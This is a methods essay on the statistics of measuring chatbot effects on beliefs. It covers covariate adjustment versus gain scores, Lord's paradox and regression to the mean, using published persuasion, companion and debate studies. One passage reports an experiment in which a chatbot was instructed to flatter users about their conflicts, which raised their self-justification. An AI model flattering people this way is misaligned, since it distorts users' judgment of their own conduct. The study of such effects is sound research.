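This means fitting a line in each arm and subtracting the control line's height from the AI line's height at the overall average starting belief. Suppose the arms are equal in size and the average starting belief across both is 50. The AI arm started at an average of 51 and finished at 55, with a slope of 0.6, so its line is at 54.4 for a starting belief of 50. The control arm started at 49 and finished at 49.2, with a slope of 0.8, so its line is at 50. The estimated effect is 4.4 points. Comparing final beliefs would have given 5.8, and comparing gain scores 3.8.

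If the researcher enters the raw starting belief without subtracting X̄, the coefficient on Z is the estimated effect for someone who starts at 0. In this example, that would be 14.4 points, although few people in the study may have started near 0.

If the arms are the same size and have the same spread of starting beliefs, ordinary adjustment also gives 4.4, because it uses a slope halfway between the two arms' slopes. The methods differ more when one arm is much larger. If three-quarters of people were in the AI arm, ordinary adjustment would use a slope of about 0.65, close to the AI arm's slope. Lin's method would in effect use 0.75, close to the smaller arm's slope, because that arm's average starting belief is noisier and so accounts for more of the imbalance. For a 2-point imbalance, the two estimates would differ by only 0.2 points.

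The two arms may also differ in how widely final beliefs scatter around the regression line. A chatbot that persuades some people and entrenches others will increase the scatter in its own arm, but the usual formula for the standard error assumes equal scatter. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 18 points among 200 people in the AI arm and 12 points among 800 controls, the correct standard error is about 1.34 points. The usual formula gives 1.06, which makes the confidence interval about a fifth too narrow. With the arm sizes reversed, the interval would be too wide. Robust standard errors, such as HC2, can be calculated without assuming equal scatter. If each person rates several beliefs, the standard errors should also be clustered by person, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

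### Why to choose the estimate in advance

A researcher who calculates all three estimates and reports the most striking one will find false effects too often. If r is 0.8 and the chatbot has no effect, each estimate has a 5% chance of being statistically significant, but the chance that at least one is significant is about 10%. Researchers can prevent this by stating which estimate they will report, which covariates they will use and whom they will exclude before they collect data. Covariate adjustment is the best default, with Lin's interaction added when the arms differ much in size.

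Liu and Zhang's August 2026 paper analyses a similar problem, which arises when researchers use a preliminary test to choose the estimate. In the designs they study, everyone receives both conditions in random order. A researcher can use only the ratings from the first period, which form an ordinary randomised experiment, or pool both periods by comparing each person's two ratings. If the spread is equal and nothing carries over between periods, pooling has a relative variance of (1 − r)/2, where r is now the correlation between a person's ratings under the two conditions. When r is 0.8, that is 0.10, compared with 0.36 for covariate adjustment. In the welfare-wording experiment by Clifford and colleagues, pooling reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033 points on a three-point scale.

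The danger is carryover, an effect of the first condition that lasts into the second period. Carryover that is equal for both orders does not bias the pooled estimate, but if it differs between them, it biases the estimate by half the difference. Many researchers therefore test for a difference and pool if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test for the treatment effect itself, and that the confidence intervals reported afterwards are too narrow. In a calculation based on the welfare experiment, these 95% intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when carryover was equal, and as little as 43.3% of the time when it differed by 0.19 points, a difference too small for the test to detect reliably.

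Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers use their knowledge of the subject to argue that any difference in carryover is small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. In the eight papers they could analyse, the average difference was about 0.35 times the estimated effect, while overturning a significant result would have taken a difference of about 1.17 times the effect. Differences in carryover therefore usually don't change the direction of an effect, but they may make its estimated size wrong.

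Carryover is hard to rule out when both conditions concern the same belief. If a chatbot raises a belief by 10 points and the whole effect lasts, people who talk to the chatbot first will show no difference between their two ratings, while those who talk to it second will show a 10-point difference. The pooled estimate is then 5 points, half the true effect. Debunking effects in the 2024 conspiracy experiments lasted for two months, so a short break between conditions would not help. Using a different belief for each condition reduces the problem, although people may still carry over a general attitude toward the chatbot.

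A study that asks for starting beliefs before assigning each person to one condition avoids this kind of carryover, because everyone has already been asked the same question. Liu and Zhang's efficiency results do not cover covariate adjustment, so they do not change the comparison of the three estimates.

### What three published designs can estimate

How we can interpret a published estimate depends on its comparison arm as well as its formula. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, measures starting beliefs and has a suitable control arm. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position on three 0-to-100 questions, at the start and again at the end. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for that position, whatever the participant thought of it. The control arm had no persuasive conversation.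 In most analyses, the researchers compared final attitudes, adjusting for covariates and using HC2 standard errors.

Compared with the control arm, the conversations moved attitudes an average of 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position, excluding ordinary drift. The large samples and the adjustment for starting attitudes also made small differences measurable. For example, giving the chatbot information about the participant added 0.43 points to its effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). If we assume for illustration that starting and final attitudes correlated at 0.8, the margin of error without that adjustment would have been 0.35 points instead of 0.21.

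Hackenburg and colleagues also used the starting ratings to check for bias from dropout. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final attitude, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that these people's attitudes had stayed at their starting ratings. Costello and colleagues made the same assumption in their own check.

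The 9.4 points measure persuasion toward a fixed position, not entrenchment. Moving toward the chatbot's position strengthened the existing view of participants who already agreed with it, but weakened the view of those who disagreed. The average over both groups could be large even if the gap between them had not changed.

A starting belief is less useful when every group receives some intervention. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that asked people about their reasons and doubts without giving them facts. Participants rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose one for each person that they had rated between 6 and 10, as close to 8 as possible. One group discussed this theory with the chatbot, another listed reservations about it, and a third listed reasons for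 believing it. A fourth group listed reservations about a statement about food, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Average belief fell significantly in all four groups, and Meyer and colleagues conclude that every intervention reduced belief. Their design cannot establish this, because no group answered the question again without an intervention. Suppose ratings of the theories average 5 and correlate at 0.9 over a few minutes. People selected at 8 would then fall by 0.3 points on average without any intervention. The paper's standard errors imply that a fall of roughly 0.2 points within one group would be statistically significant, so regression to the mean alone could produce significant falls.

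The researchers also regressed gain scores on the assigned condition, with controls for age, education, sex and race. Belief fell by 0.06 points more after the chatbot than after the food task, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 points more to 0.26 points less. This difference is hard to interpret because people in the conspiracy groups had to agree with at least one conspiracy theory to stay in the study, while people in the food group had to agree with a food statement. The researchers also used different rules to choose the statement. The groups could therefore differ in their starting beliefs and expected drift, despite the random assignment.

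The three conspiracy groups went through the same selection, so comparisons among them are fair. Belief fell 0.03 points more after the chatbot than after listing reasons, and 0.24 points less than after listing reservations. No difference between groups was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.074). The experiment gives no sign that the chatbot worked better than a written task, and it doesn't show whether any of the tasks worked. Covariate adjustment would not have improved much on gain scores, because the selection rule left little variation in starting beliefs.

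Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured people's judgments only after they had encountered the AI. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Those who talked with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75).

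Because people were randomly assigned, these differences in final ratings are unbiased estimates of the average effect. A starting rating would have made the estimates more precise, but the effect on how much people felt they were in the right was large enough to measure without one. Leaving out the starting rating also avoided any pressure on people to stay consistent with a first answer.

The comparison arm limits the conclusion more. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.03 points are therefore the difference between hearing approval and hearing disapproval. That difference could come entirely from the approving chatbot raising people's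 ratings, entirely from the disapproving one lowering them, or from both. The other two experiments, in which people read a single reply to an imagined conflict, also compared approval with disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval. A control arm in which people discussed an unrelated topic would have avoided this problem, since the chatbot would not have needed to give a neutral opinion about the conflict. A starting rating alone would not have been enough, because people's judgments might change after they describe a conflict at length, whatever the chatbot replies.

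Without a starting rating, we also cannot tell whether people moved further toward the side they already held. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Someone who arrived feeling mostly at fault and left feeling justified would raise the sycophantic arm's average despite having changed sides. The result is strong evidence that a chatbot's approval or disapproval affects how people judge their own conduct. It is compatible with entrenchment but does not measure it.

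## Comparing groups that were not randomised: Lord's paradox

Under random assignment, gain scores and covariate adjustment give the same result on average because the two arms start out alike. When people choose how much to use a chatbot, heavy and light users often differ from the start, and the two methods can then give different results no matter how large the study is. This is called Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967.

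### Two statisticians and a dining hall

In Lord's invented example, a university wants to know how the food in its dining halls affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between the sexes. It weighs every student in September and again in June. One statistician finds that the average weight of each sex has not changed, and sees no sign that the diet affected anyone. A second statistician uses covariate adjustment, which in effect compares boys and girls who weighed the same in September. Among these students the boys weigh more in June, so the second statistician concludes that boys gained significantly more.

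Both calculations are correct. If a boy and a girl both weigh 65 kg in September, the boy may be light for his sex and the girl heavy for hers. By June, the boy will tend to have gained weight and the girl to have lost some, because each tends to move toward the average for their own sex, even though neither group's average has changed.

Tennant and colleagues point out that Lord never names an alternative to the dining-hall diet, so both statisticians are comparing the sexes rather than diets. Lord wrote that "there simply is no logical or statistical procedure that can be counted on" to allow for pre-existing differences between groups (quoted in Pearl, 2016, *Lord's Paradox Revisited*).

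### The same disagreement among chatbot users

Suppose a researcher asks heavy and light chatbot users to rate a claim, then asks them again a year later. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Average starting belief | Average final belief | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Light users | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Within each group, people who start one point higher finish 0.8 points higher on average. Gain scores show no difference between the groups. Heavy users started 20 points higher, so covariate adjustment predicts that they will finish 0.8 × 20 = 16 points higher. They finish 20 points higher, so the adjusted estimate of the effect of heavy use is 4 points.

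As in a randomised study, both methods start with the gap between the groups' final averages and subtract a multiple of the starting gap. The multiple is 1 for gain scores and the within-group slope, b, for covariate adjustment, so

covariate-adjusted estimate − gain-score estimate = (1 − b) × starting gap

which is 0.2 × 20 = 4 here. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, stress that this is a purely numerical result, true of any dataset. The estimates agree only if the groups start level or the slope is 1.

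Ding and Li's reanalyses of two older studies show that gain scores and covariate adjustment can give different estimates or nearly the same one. Before New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, its fast-food restaurants had on average about 3 fewer full-time-equivalent employees than those in Pennsylvania, and the slope was 0.475. The estimated effect of the rise was 2.4 extra employees per restaurant with gain scores and 0.9 with covariate adjustment. In a study of how flood relief affected German voting, the slope was 0.997, and the two methods gave nearly identical estimates even though the districts differed at the start.

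Adding the starting belief to a regression of gain scores gives the same answer as ordinary covariate adjustment (Tennant, Arnold and colleagues, 2019, *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*), so it is not a compromise between the two methods.

### Two explanations for one table

The chatbot may have had no effect. Suppose heavy users have always believed the claim more strongly, nobody's true belief changes, and the slope is 0.8 only because a fifth of the variation within each group is measurement error. Among people who first answered 60, heavy users should next average 62, because 60 is 10 points below their group's average of 70. Light users should average 58, because 60 is 10 points above their group's average of 50. Covariate adjustment treats this 4-point difference as an effect of the chatbot, while gain scores correctly show no effect.

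Alternatively, the ratings may be accurate, but the beliefs themselves may rise and fall with the news. People who believe the claim unusually strongly when the survey begins start using a chatbot heavily to discuss it. Without the chatbot, beliefs would on average have moved a fifth of the way to 50 over the year, and the heavy users would have dropped from 70 to 66. They stayed at 70, so the chatbot kept their belief 4 points higher than it would have been. Here covariate adjustment gives the right answer, and gain scores miss real entrenchment because the chatbot prevented a decline instead of causing a rise.

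Both explanations produce the same averages and the same slope. They differ in where the heavy users' ratings would have gone without AI, which could be toward their own average of 70 or toward a shared average of 50. Each method assumes an answer:

- Gain scores assume that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Economists call this parallel trends.
- Covariate adjustment assumes that, without AI, heavy and light users with the same starting belief would have had the same average final belief. Ding and Li call this ignorability.

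Nobody can observe what the heavy users would have believed without AI, so the data cannot confirm either assumption. The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale. Groups that change by the same number of points do not change equally if the researcher converts the ratings to odds, and a group near 100 has little room to match another group's rise.

A rating from a year before the study can help. If the heavy users' beliefs are stable, they should have averaged 70 then too. If they were surveyed at a temporary high, and beliefs fluctuate in the same way from year to year, they should have averaged about 66. The earlier rating must predate their heavy use, or it may already include an effect of the chatbot. Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline had more power in randomized studies*, recommends two baseline measurements and two control groups for studies of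 this kind.

### How people came to be in each group

Covariate adjustment is the right method when the starting rating decides who gets the treatment. Suppose a website offers a chatbot to everyone who rates a claim above 60. Because these people were selected for their high ratings, their average will drift down whether or not they use the chatbot. Comparing people with the same starting rating accounts for this drift, whereas comparing gain scores includes it in the estimated effect of the chatbot.

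*Change Score Analysis versus ANCOVA in Pretest/Posttest Designs* (Mary, Berger and colleagues) gives an example with 16 students. Only those who scored below the average of 10 on a test received extra teaching. The taught group rose from 5.5 to 7.0 and the other group fell from 14.5 to 13.0, so comparing gain scores gives an apparent teaching effect of 3 points. Covariate adjustment reduces the difference to 0.8 points, which is far from significant (p = 0.778).

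Heavy and light chatbot users are more like Lord's boys and girls, because nobody sorted them by their rating. *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (Van Breukelen, 2013) proves that adjusting for the first rating as a covariate is equivalent to modelling both ratings and assuming no group difference at the start. That assumption is reasonable when the groups were randomised, but not when they have long held different views.

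The same paper shows that even after correcting for measurement error, the researcher has to know how the groups formed to choose between gain scores and covariate adjustment. If the researcher assumes that the groups truly differed at the start, the correction gives the same result as gain scores. In the invented table, dividing the slope of 0.8 by a reliability of 0.8 gives a slope of 1, and the adjusted estimate becomes 20 − 20 = 0. If the researcher assumes no true difference at the start, the correction gives the same result as covariate adjustment.

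Wright (2020) uses simulations in *Allocation to Groups* to reach a similar conclusion, that covariate adjustment is preferable if the starting score influences who joins each group, and that gain scores may be appropriate otherwise. In studies of chatbot use, a belief can be one of the reasons people start talking to a chatbot. For example, someone who has just become convinced of a conspiracy theory may open one to discuss it. The advice in the title of a 2021 note in a Norwegian medical journal, *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies*, is therefore too sweeping for these studies.

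### When AI use came before the first rating

Tennant and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If people's starting beliefs influenced how much they later used AI, the diagram has an arrow from starting belief to AI use. The starting belief is then a confounder, a common cause of AI use and the final belief, and the researcher should hold it fixed.

But heavy users may have been talking to chatbots for years before the first survey. Their AI use could then have affected their starting belief, making it a mediator, a step through which AI use affects the final belief. Suppose chatbots had already raised the heavy users' average from 50 to 70 before the study began. The total effect would be 20 points, but gain scores would still give 0 and covariate adjustment 4. At best, covariate adjustment estimates only the part of the effect that did not pass through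 the starting belief.

Tennant and colleagues are much more critical of gain scores than van Breukelen. They divide change into change already determined by the starting value, random variation, and change from new causes. They argue that only the last of these can include an effect of the exposure, and that a gain score does not isolate it because it subtracts the whole starting value instead of the share that would have carried over.

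They illustrate this with simulated data based on Lord's example. Boys weigh 12 kg more than girls at both times, and the true direct effect of sex on final weight, excluding its effect through starting weight, is 6 kg. Comparing gain scores gives an estimate of 0 kg. Covariate adjustment gives the correct 6.0 kg if starting weight is measured without error, 7.8 kg if it is measured with some error, and 7.0 kg if the researcher averages two such measurements. Measurement error raises the estimate because it flattens the slope relating final weight to starting weight, so the adjustment subtracts too little of the starting gap.

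The simulation shows that gain scores can miss a real effect, but not that they usually do. It used a true slope of 0.5, so half of the 12 kg gap would have disappeared without a continuing effect of sex. If true weights had been perfectly stable, with the same measurement error, gain scores would correctly have shown no new effect, while covariate adjustment would have wrongly shown one of about 3.6 kg. The simulation therefore matches the explanation in which heavy users' beliefs would have drifted back.

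A second simulation added physical activity, which differed between the sexes and affected weight at both times. Covariate adjustment then gave 2.4 kg instead of the correct 6 kg, even with perfect measurement. A more elaborate method, g-computation, gave the right answer, but it works only if the researcher has measured the confounder.

*Examining Lord's Paradox from Causal Inference Perspective* (2026), a simulation study from Virginia Tech, adds an unmeasured confounder. It finds that gain scores are unbiased only under restrictive conditions, notably when the confounder affects both measurements equally. Covariate adjustment is unbiased under a wider range of conditions but is more affected by an unreliable starting measurement. The two estimates often differ and can have opposite signs.

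Gain scores and covariate adjustment can give effects with opposite signs, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, but distrust of institutions makes people use chatbots more and believe a claim more. Distrust raises heavy users' average belief by 20 points at the start and 18 at the end, and the slope of final belief on initial belief is 0.8. Gain scores give 18 − 20 = −2, as if the chatbot had weakened the belief. Covariate adjustment gives 18 − (0.8 × 20) = +2, as if the chatbot had strengthened it.

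Another Virginia Tech dissertation, Shin (2026), *A Graphical Approach to Identifying Structural Bias Using Directed Acyclic Graphs*, finds that diagrams can locate the sources of bias in covariate adjustment but cannot by themselves give its exact size, because that also depends on a scaling factor. Shin derives this factor from a standard theorem about regression.

### Using the two estimates as limits

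A researcher who cannot choose between the assumptions can report both estimates. Ding and Li show that the order of the two estimates is predictable under two conditions, even if the relationship between starting and final beliefs is not linear. In the comparison group, the expected final belief must rise by less than one point for each extra point of starting belief, at every starting level. One group must also start lower throughout the distribution, meaning that for any level of starting belief, the share of members at or below that level is at least as large in that group as in the other. The researcher can check both conditions in the data.

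If the AI group starts higher, the gain-score estimate is then no larger than the covariate-adjusted one, as in the invented table, where the estimates are 0 and 4. If the AI group starts lower, the order reverses. If either method's assumption is true, the true effect equals that method's estimate, which is one end of the range.

The effect can also lie inside the range. Suppose the slope of 0.8 comes partly from noise, with a reliability of 0.9 within each group, and partly from true beliefs, which would have moved one-ninth of the way toward 50 without AI. The heavy users would then have averaged 67.8, so the effect is 2.2 points.

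However, the effect can lie outside the range if neither assumption holds. Suppose beliefs are otherwise stable, but heavy users also listen to podcasts that would have raised their average by 5 points. If their average stayed at 70, the chatbot lowered it by 5 points, and neither estimate, 0 or 4, is near the true effect. The methods can agree closely and still be wrong, because two groups that start with the same average might have changed differently without the chatbot. Ding and Li therefore recommend adding sensitivity analyses, which show how the result would change if the assumptions were wrong.

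### Companion users followed for a year

Observational studies of AI users more often measure well-being than belief, but they face the same problem. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. The participants themselves chose how intensely to use it, whether to treat it as a companion and how much to confide in it.

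The researchers adjusted later well-being for well-being at the start. Engagement at the start did not directly predict later well-being. But people who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and more engagement then was associated with lower well-being. This indirect association was small (−0.02 to −0.03 in standardised units) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.025 to 0.048).

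Covariate adjustment could produce a small negative association even if nobody's well-being had changed. Suppose heavy users are consistently 0.4 SD less happy than light users, and that noise and passing ups and downs reduce the slope of follow-up on baseline well-being to 0.7. Covariate adjustment would then leave the heavy users 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 SD lower. In the study, each additional SD of engagement at follow-up went with well-being about 0.07 to 0.08 SD lower, including the part that the researchers attribute to less time with other people. If the more engaged users were less happy to begin with, gain scores would have given a less negative estimate, so it would have helped to report both estimates.

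The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the second survey measured engagement and well-being at the same time. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year might have become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier does not rule this out. The study shows that people who remain heavily engaged tend to be somewhat less happy than others who started with similar well-being, but it does not show whether the chatbots are responsible.

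Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation when groups move apart, because it would draw them together. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, comments by previously liberal users of an online platform became more liberal, and comments by previously conservative users became more conservative. The shift was concentrated among less active users. Their earlier leaning is probably harder to measure, so regression to the mean should have moved them inward the most. But the paper suggests that these users were more likely to have a language model write for them, so their more partisan comments do not necessarily reflect more partisan beliefs.

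### Subgroups in randomised trials

Lord's paradox also arises in randomised trials when researchers compare how much different groups changed, such as Democrats and Republicans, believers and sceptics, or frequent AI users and infrequent ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with the chatbot, but not to these groups.

Suppose a chatbot argues against a claim. In the chatbot arm, believers who started at an average of 80 fall by 14 points, and sceptics who started at 20 fall by 2. Believers seem far more persuadable. In the control arm, however, believers fall by 6 points and sceptics rise by 6, which is what regression to the mean predicts if the overall average is 50 and the reliability is 0.8. The chatbot's effect is therefore −14 − (−6) = −8 points for believers and −2 − 6 = −8 points for sceptics. The invented numbers are:

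| Group | Change with chatbot | Change in control arm | Effect of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | −14 | −6 | −8 |
| Sceptics | −2 | +6 | −8 |

Researchers can safely compare treated and control participants within each group, because participants were randomly assigned to the arms and should drift equally in both. They can then compare the two groups' treatment effects, usually by testing an interaction between group and treatment in a regression. Conlon and Schwardmann compared frequent and infrequent AI users this way. Comparing only the groups' raw changes in the chatbot arm mixes the chatbot's effect with each group's drift.

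*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) illustrates the difference between the two approaches. The study randomly assigned 375 people to discuss a psychological myth they believed with an AI tutor, read a textbook-style passage about it, or chat with an AI about something unrelated. Across all three arms, belief fell less among people who were more familiar with AI. Each extra point on a seven-point familiarity scale was associated with a fall in belief that was 3.58 points smaller (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 6.19), after adjusting for arm, trust in AI and use of AI.

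This estimate pools people whom the AI tried to correct with people who chatted about dogs and cats, so it does not show that familiarity with AI makes people harder to persuade. The relevant test is whether familiarity changed the tutor's effect relative to the unrelated chat, and none of the interactions was significant (all p > 0.17). Drift is unlikely to explain the whole 3.58 points, since belief in the unrelated-chat arm fell by only about 4 points on average immediately after the chat. But familiarity and use of AI were strongly correlated (0.74), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, and familiarity alone had a correlation of only −0.07 with the change in belief.

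Raw comparisons would have been riskier at the follow-ups. The researchers targeted each person's strongest belief out of 16 myths, which favours ratings that were too high by chance. In the unrelated-chat arm, the targeted belief started at 89, while the average across all 16 was about 47. With the pilot study's ten-day retest correlation of 0.733, the drift formula gives an expected fall of about 11 points, and belief fell by 11 points over ten days. The close match is partly luck, because the formula should use the average rating across participants for each person's targeted myth, which was probably above 47. After two months, belief in this arm had fallen by 14 points, although the chat had not corrected the myth.

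Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that observational studies cannot separate AI's effects from pre-existing differences, so they randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. This effect was larger among people with older accounts (p = 0.021) but did not vary with their usual daily time with AI (p = 0.965).

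Ordinary drift cannot explain why the effect differs between older and newer accounts, because each comparison is between people who gave up AI for two weeks and similar users who gave it up for a day. But the study did not randomise account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs or social lives, so the result does not establish that longer use caused the larger effect.

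The same problem arises when participants choose how much to use a chatbot during a trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, plots loneliness and other outcomes against daily use while holding their initial values fixed. Daily use was not randomly assigned, so these plots compare self-selected users and depend on the same assumption as any other covariate adjustment.

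Random assignment also does not prevent Lord's paradox if the first rating comes too late. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 pairs of employees at the retailer Gap to two versions of an AI training day. The treatment pairs first had to follow a strict procedure for writing a document with AI, which many could not get to work. All the treatment pairs then had training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The control pairs wrote as they liked and then had standard software training.

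The researchers first measured beliefs after the writing task, when the treatment group was already 0.34 SD less positive about AI than the control group (p = 0.008). By the end of the day, treated employees' belief in exploring and experimenting with AI had risen by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's had fallen by 0.02. The difference in gain scores was significant (p = 0.013 after correction for multiple tests). With covariate adjustment, none of the belief measures differed significantly between the groups.

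The groups were formed by chance, so they probably began the day with similar beliefs. If a frustrating task had temporarily lowered the treatment group's ratings, the ratings would have tended to recover without any special training, which favours covariate adjustment. Farach and colleagues also conclude that recovery probably explains the rise. However, the control group trained in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon. The researchers also caution that adjusting for a rating the treatment has already affected can introduce its own bias. Asking about beliefs before the writing task would have let them estimate the effect of the whole day without this bias, but not the effect of the partnership training alone.

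## Testing whether the starting belief predicts the change

If a chatbot drives people further apart, those who start high should tend to rise and those who start low to fall. Many researchers look for this pattern by regressing the gain score, Y − X, on the starting belief, X. A positive slope suggests that views spread apart, and a negative slope that they drew together. But measurement error lowers the slope, often by more than a chatbot could plausibly raise it.

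### How noise changes the slope

Write γ for the true slope, which is how much true change rises with each extra point of true starting belief:

true change = a + γ(T − μ) + variation unrelated to T

Here a is the average change and μ is the group's average starting belief. The regression uses ratings instead of true beliefs, so the covariance between Y − X and X has two parts. True beliefs contribute γ times the variance of T. The first error, e, raises X and lowers Y − X by the same amount, so it contributes minus the variance of e. Dividing both parts by the variance of X gives

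expected slope = ργ − (1 − ρ)

if the errors in the two ratings are independent. With a reliability of 0.8 and a true slope of 0.1, the expected slope is 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12. Views have spread apart, but the regression shows them drawing together. At this reliability, the true slope would have to exceed 0.25 before the estimate turned positive.

*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a guide for medical researchers, calls the underlying problem mathematical coupling, because the first measurement is part of both the starting score and the change. Coupling alone can produce a strong correlation. If two sets of scores are unrelated and have the same spread, the first score and the change correlate at −0.71, according to *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke recovery.

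Regressing the final belief (Y) on the starting belief (X), instead of regressing the gain score on it, does not avoid the problem. The slope is always exactly 1 higher than the gain-score slope, so the two regressions contain the same information, as *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows for the equivalent pair in stroke research. If nobody's belief changes, the expected slope of Y on X is ρ, so comparing it with 1 is the same mistake as comparing the gain-score slope with 0.

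Even a correctly estimated γ measures divergence, and people can diverge without anyone becoming entrenched in the belief. Suppose a chatbot argues against a claim, and a person whose true starting belief is T changes by 0.1 × (T − 50) − 8 points. Believers at 90 would fall by 4 points, and sceptics at 10 would fall by 12 if the scale went below 0. The gap between them would widen by 8 points, even though the believers had become less convinced. A study should therefore report the estimated effect at high and low starting beliefs as well as the slope.

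### Subtracting the control arm's slope

Random assignment gives both arms the same expected reliability at the start, so noise lowers both slopes by 1 − ρ. Subtracting one slope from the other leaves

treated slope − control slope = ρ(γ treated − γ control)

In the example, the control slope is −0.20 and the treated slope is −0.12. The difference is +0.08, which has the right sign but is a fifth smaller than the true difference of 0.1. The difference in slopes is the interaction between treatment and starting belief in Lin's regression. Costello and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to check whether debunking worked on the firmest believers.

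The subtraction works only if the first error carries over equally in both arms. Let κ be the fraction of the first error that returns in the second rating, because people remember their answer or are still in the same mood. Each arm's slope is then ργ − (1 − ρ)(1 − κ), and the difference becomes

ρ(γ treated − γ control) + (1 − ρ)(κ treated − κ control)

Suppose four-fifths of the error returns among controls who answer again almost immediately, but only one-fifth returns after a long chat. The second term is then 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.12. Adding this to the real 0.08 makes the difference between the slopes −0.04, so the chatbot wrongly appears to have drawn people together. A control conversation of similar length would keep the two values of κ close.

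The test also needs a large sample. In the invented group with a standard deviation of 20 and a before-and-after correlation of 0.8, detecting a slope difference of 0.08 with 80% power takes about 880 people per arm. Detecting an average effect of 3 points takes about 250 per arm.

### A spoken debate about feminism

The British experiment *The AI's Poker Face* reports enough detail to apply this test. The question was whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). One chatbot took each position, and the non-directive chatbot took neither. The conversations, all with GPT-4o, lasted about ten minutes on average. Control participants instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

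The published standard deviations are enough to recover the control arm's correlation and slope. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 2.50 before the recording and 2.72 after it, and the changes had one of 0.92. The variance of a change equals the two variances added together, minus twice the covariance, so

correlation = (2.50² + 2.72² − 0.92²) ÷ (2 × 2.50 × 2.72) ≈ 0.94

slope of Y on X = 0.94 × 2.72 ÷ 2.50 ≈ 1.02

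Both match the figures in the paper. The slope should have been 0.94 if that were the reliability, the errors were independent and nobody's belief had changed, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 1.07. Participants may have remembered their first answers and repeated them, errors included. Stating their views aloud may also have pushed those views far enough apart to offset regression to the mean. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

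All three chatbot arms had flatter slopes than the control arm. The table gives the differences in slope and the regression's estimated effects for people who started at 2 and at 8.

| Chatbot's position | Slope minus control slope | 95% confidence interval | Effect at 2 | Effect at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.73 |
| Not far enough | −0.25 | −0.35 to −0.14 | −0.21 | −1.71 |
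| Too far | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 | +0.56 | +0.20 |

None of these chatbots drove opinions apart relative to the control arm. The one arguing that feminism had not gone far enough had little effect on people who already agreed and a large effect on people who disagreed. Its results look much as if people had moved a quarter of the way toward a rating of about 1. The chatbot with no assigned position had a similar but weaker effect, as if people had moved an eighth of the way toward a rating of about 2. This second chatbot seems to have pulled people on both sides toward the same view of feminism.

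The ends of the scale explain some of this pattern. Suppose the "not far enough" chatbot would otherwise lower every rating by 1 point, but a tenth of the participants start at 0 and cannot go lower. The floor alone would then produce a slope difference of about −0.06, given this arm's average and spread, which is about a quarter of the observed −0.25.

The researchers checked this by leaving out people who started below 2 or above 8, and the estimates stayed about the same size. They also fitted a model designed for scales with fixed ends. In that model, the interaction was still statistically significant for the "not far enough" chatbot, but no longer for the chatbot with no position. The ends of the scale therefore probably explain only a small part of the −0.25 for the "not far enough" chatbot, while the evidence for the −0.12 for the chatbot with no position is fragile.

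Unequal forgetting is another possible explanation, because recording a short statement takes much less time than a ten-minute conversation. Even with a reliability of 0.88, forgetting alone could produce −0.12 only if people remembered their whole first error in the control arm and none of it in the chatbot arm. For forgetting to produce −0.25, the reliability would also have to be as low as 0.75. Forgetting should also have affected all the chatbot arms about equally, yet the "too far" arm's difference was only −0.06. The gap of 0.19 between the two arms with assigned positions is about three times its standard error, so what the chatbots argued must have mattered.

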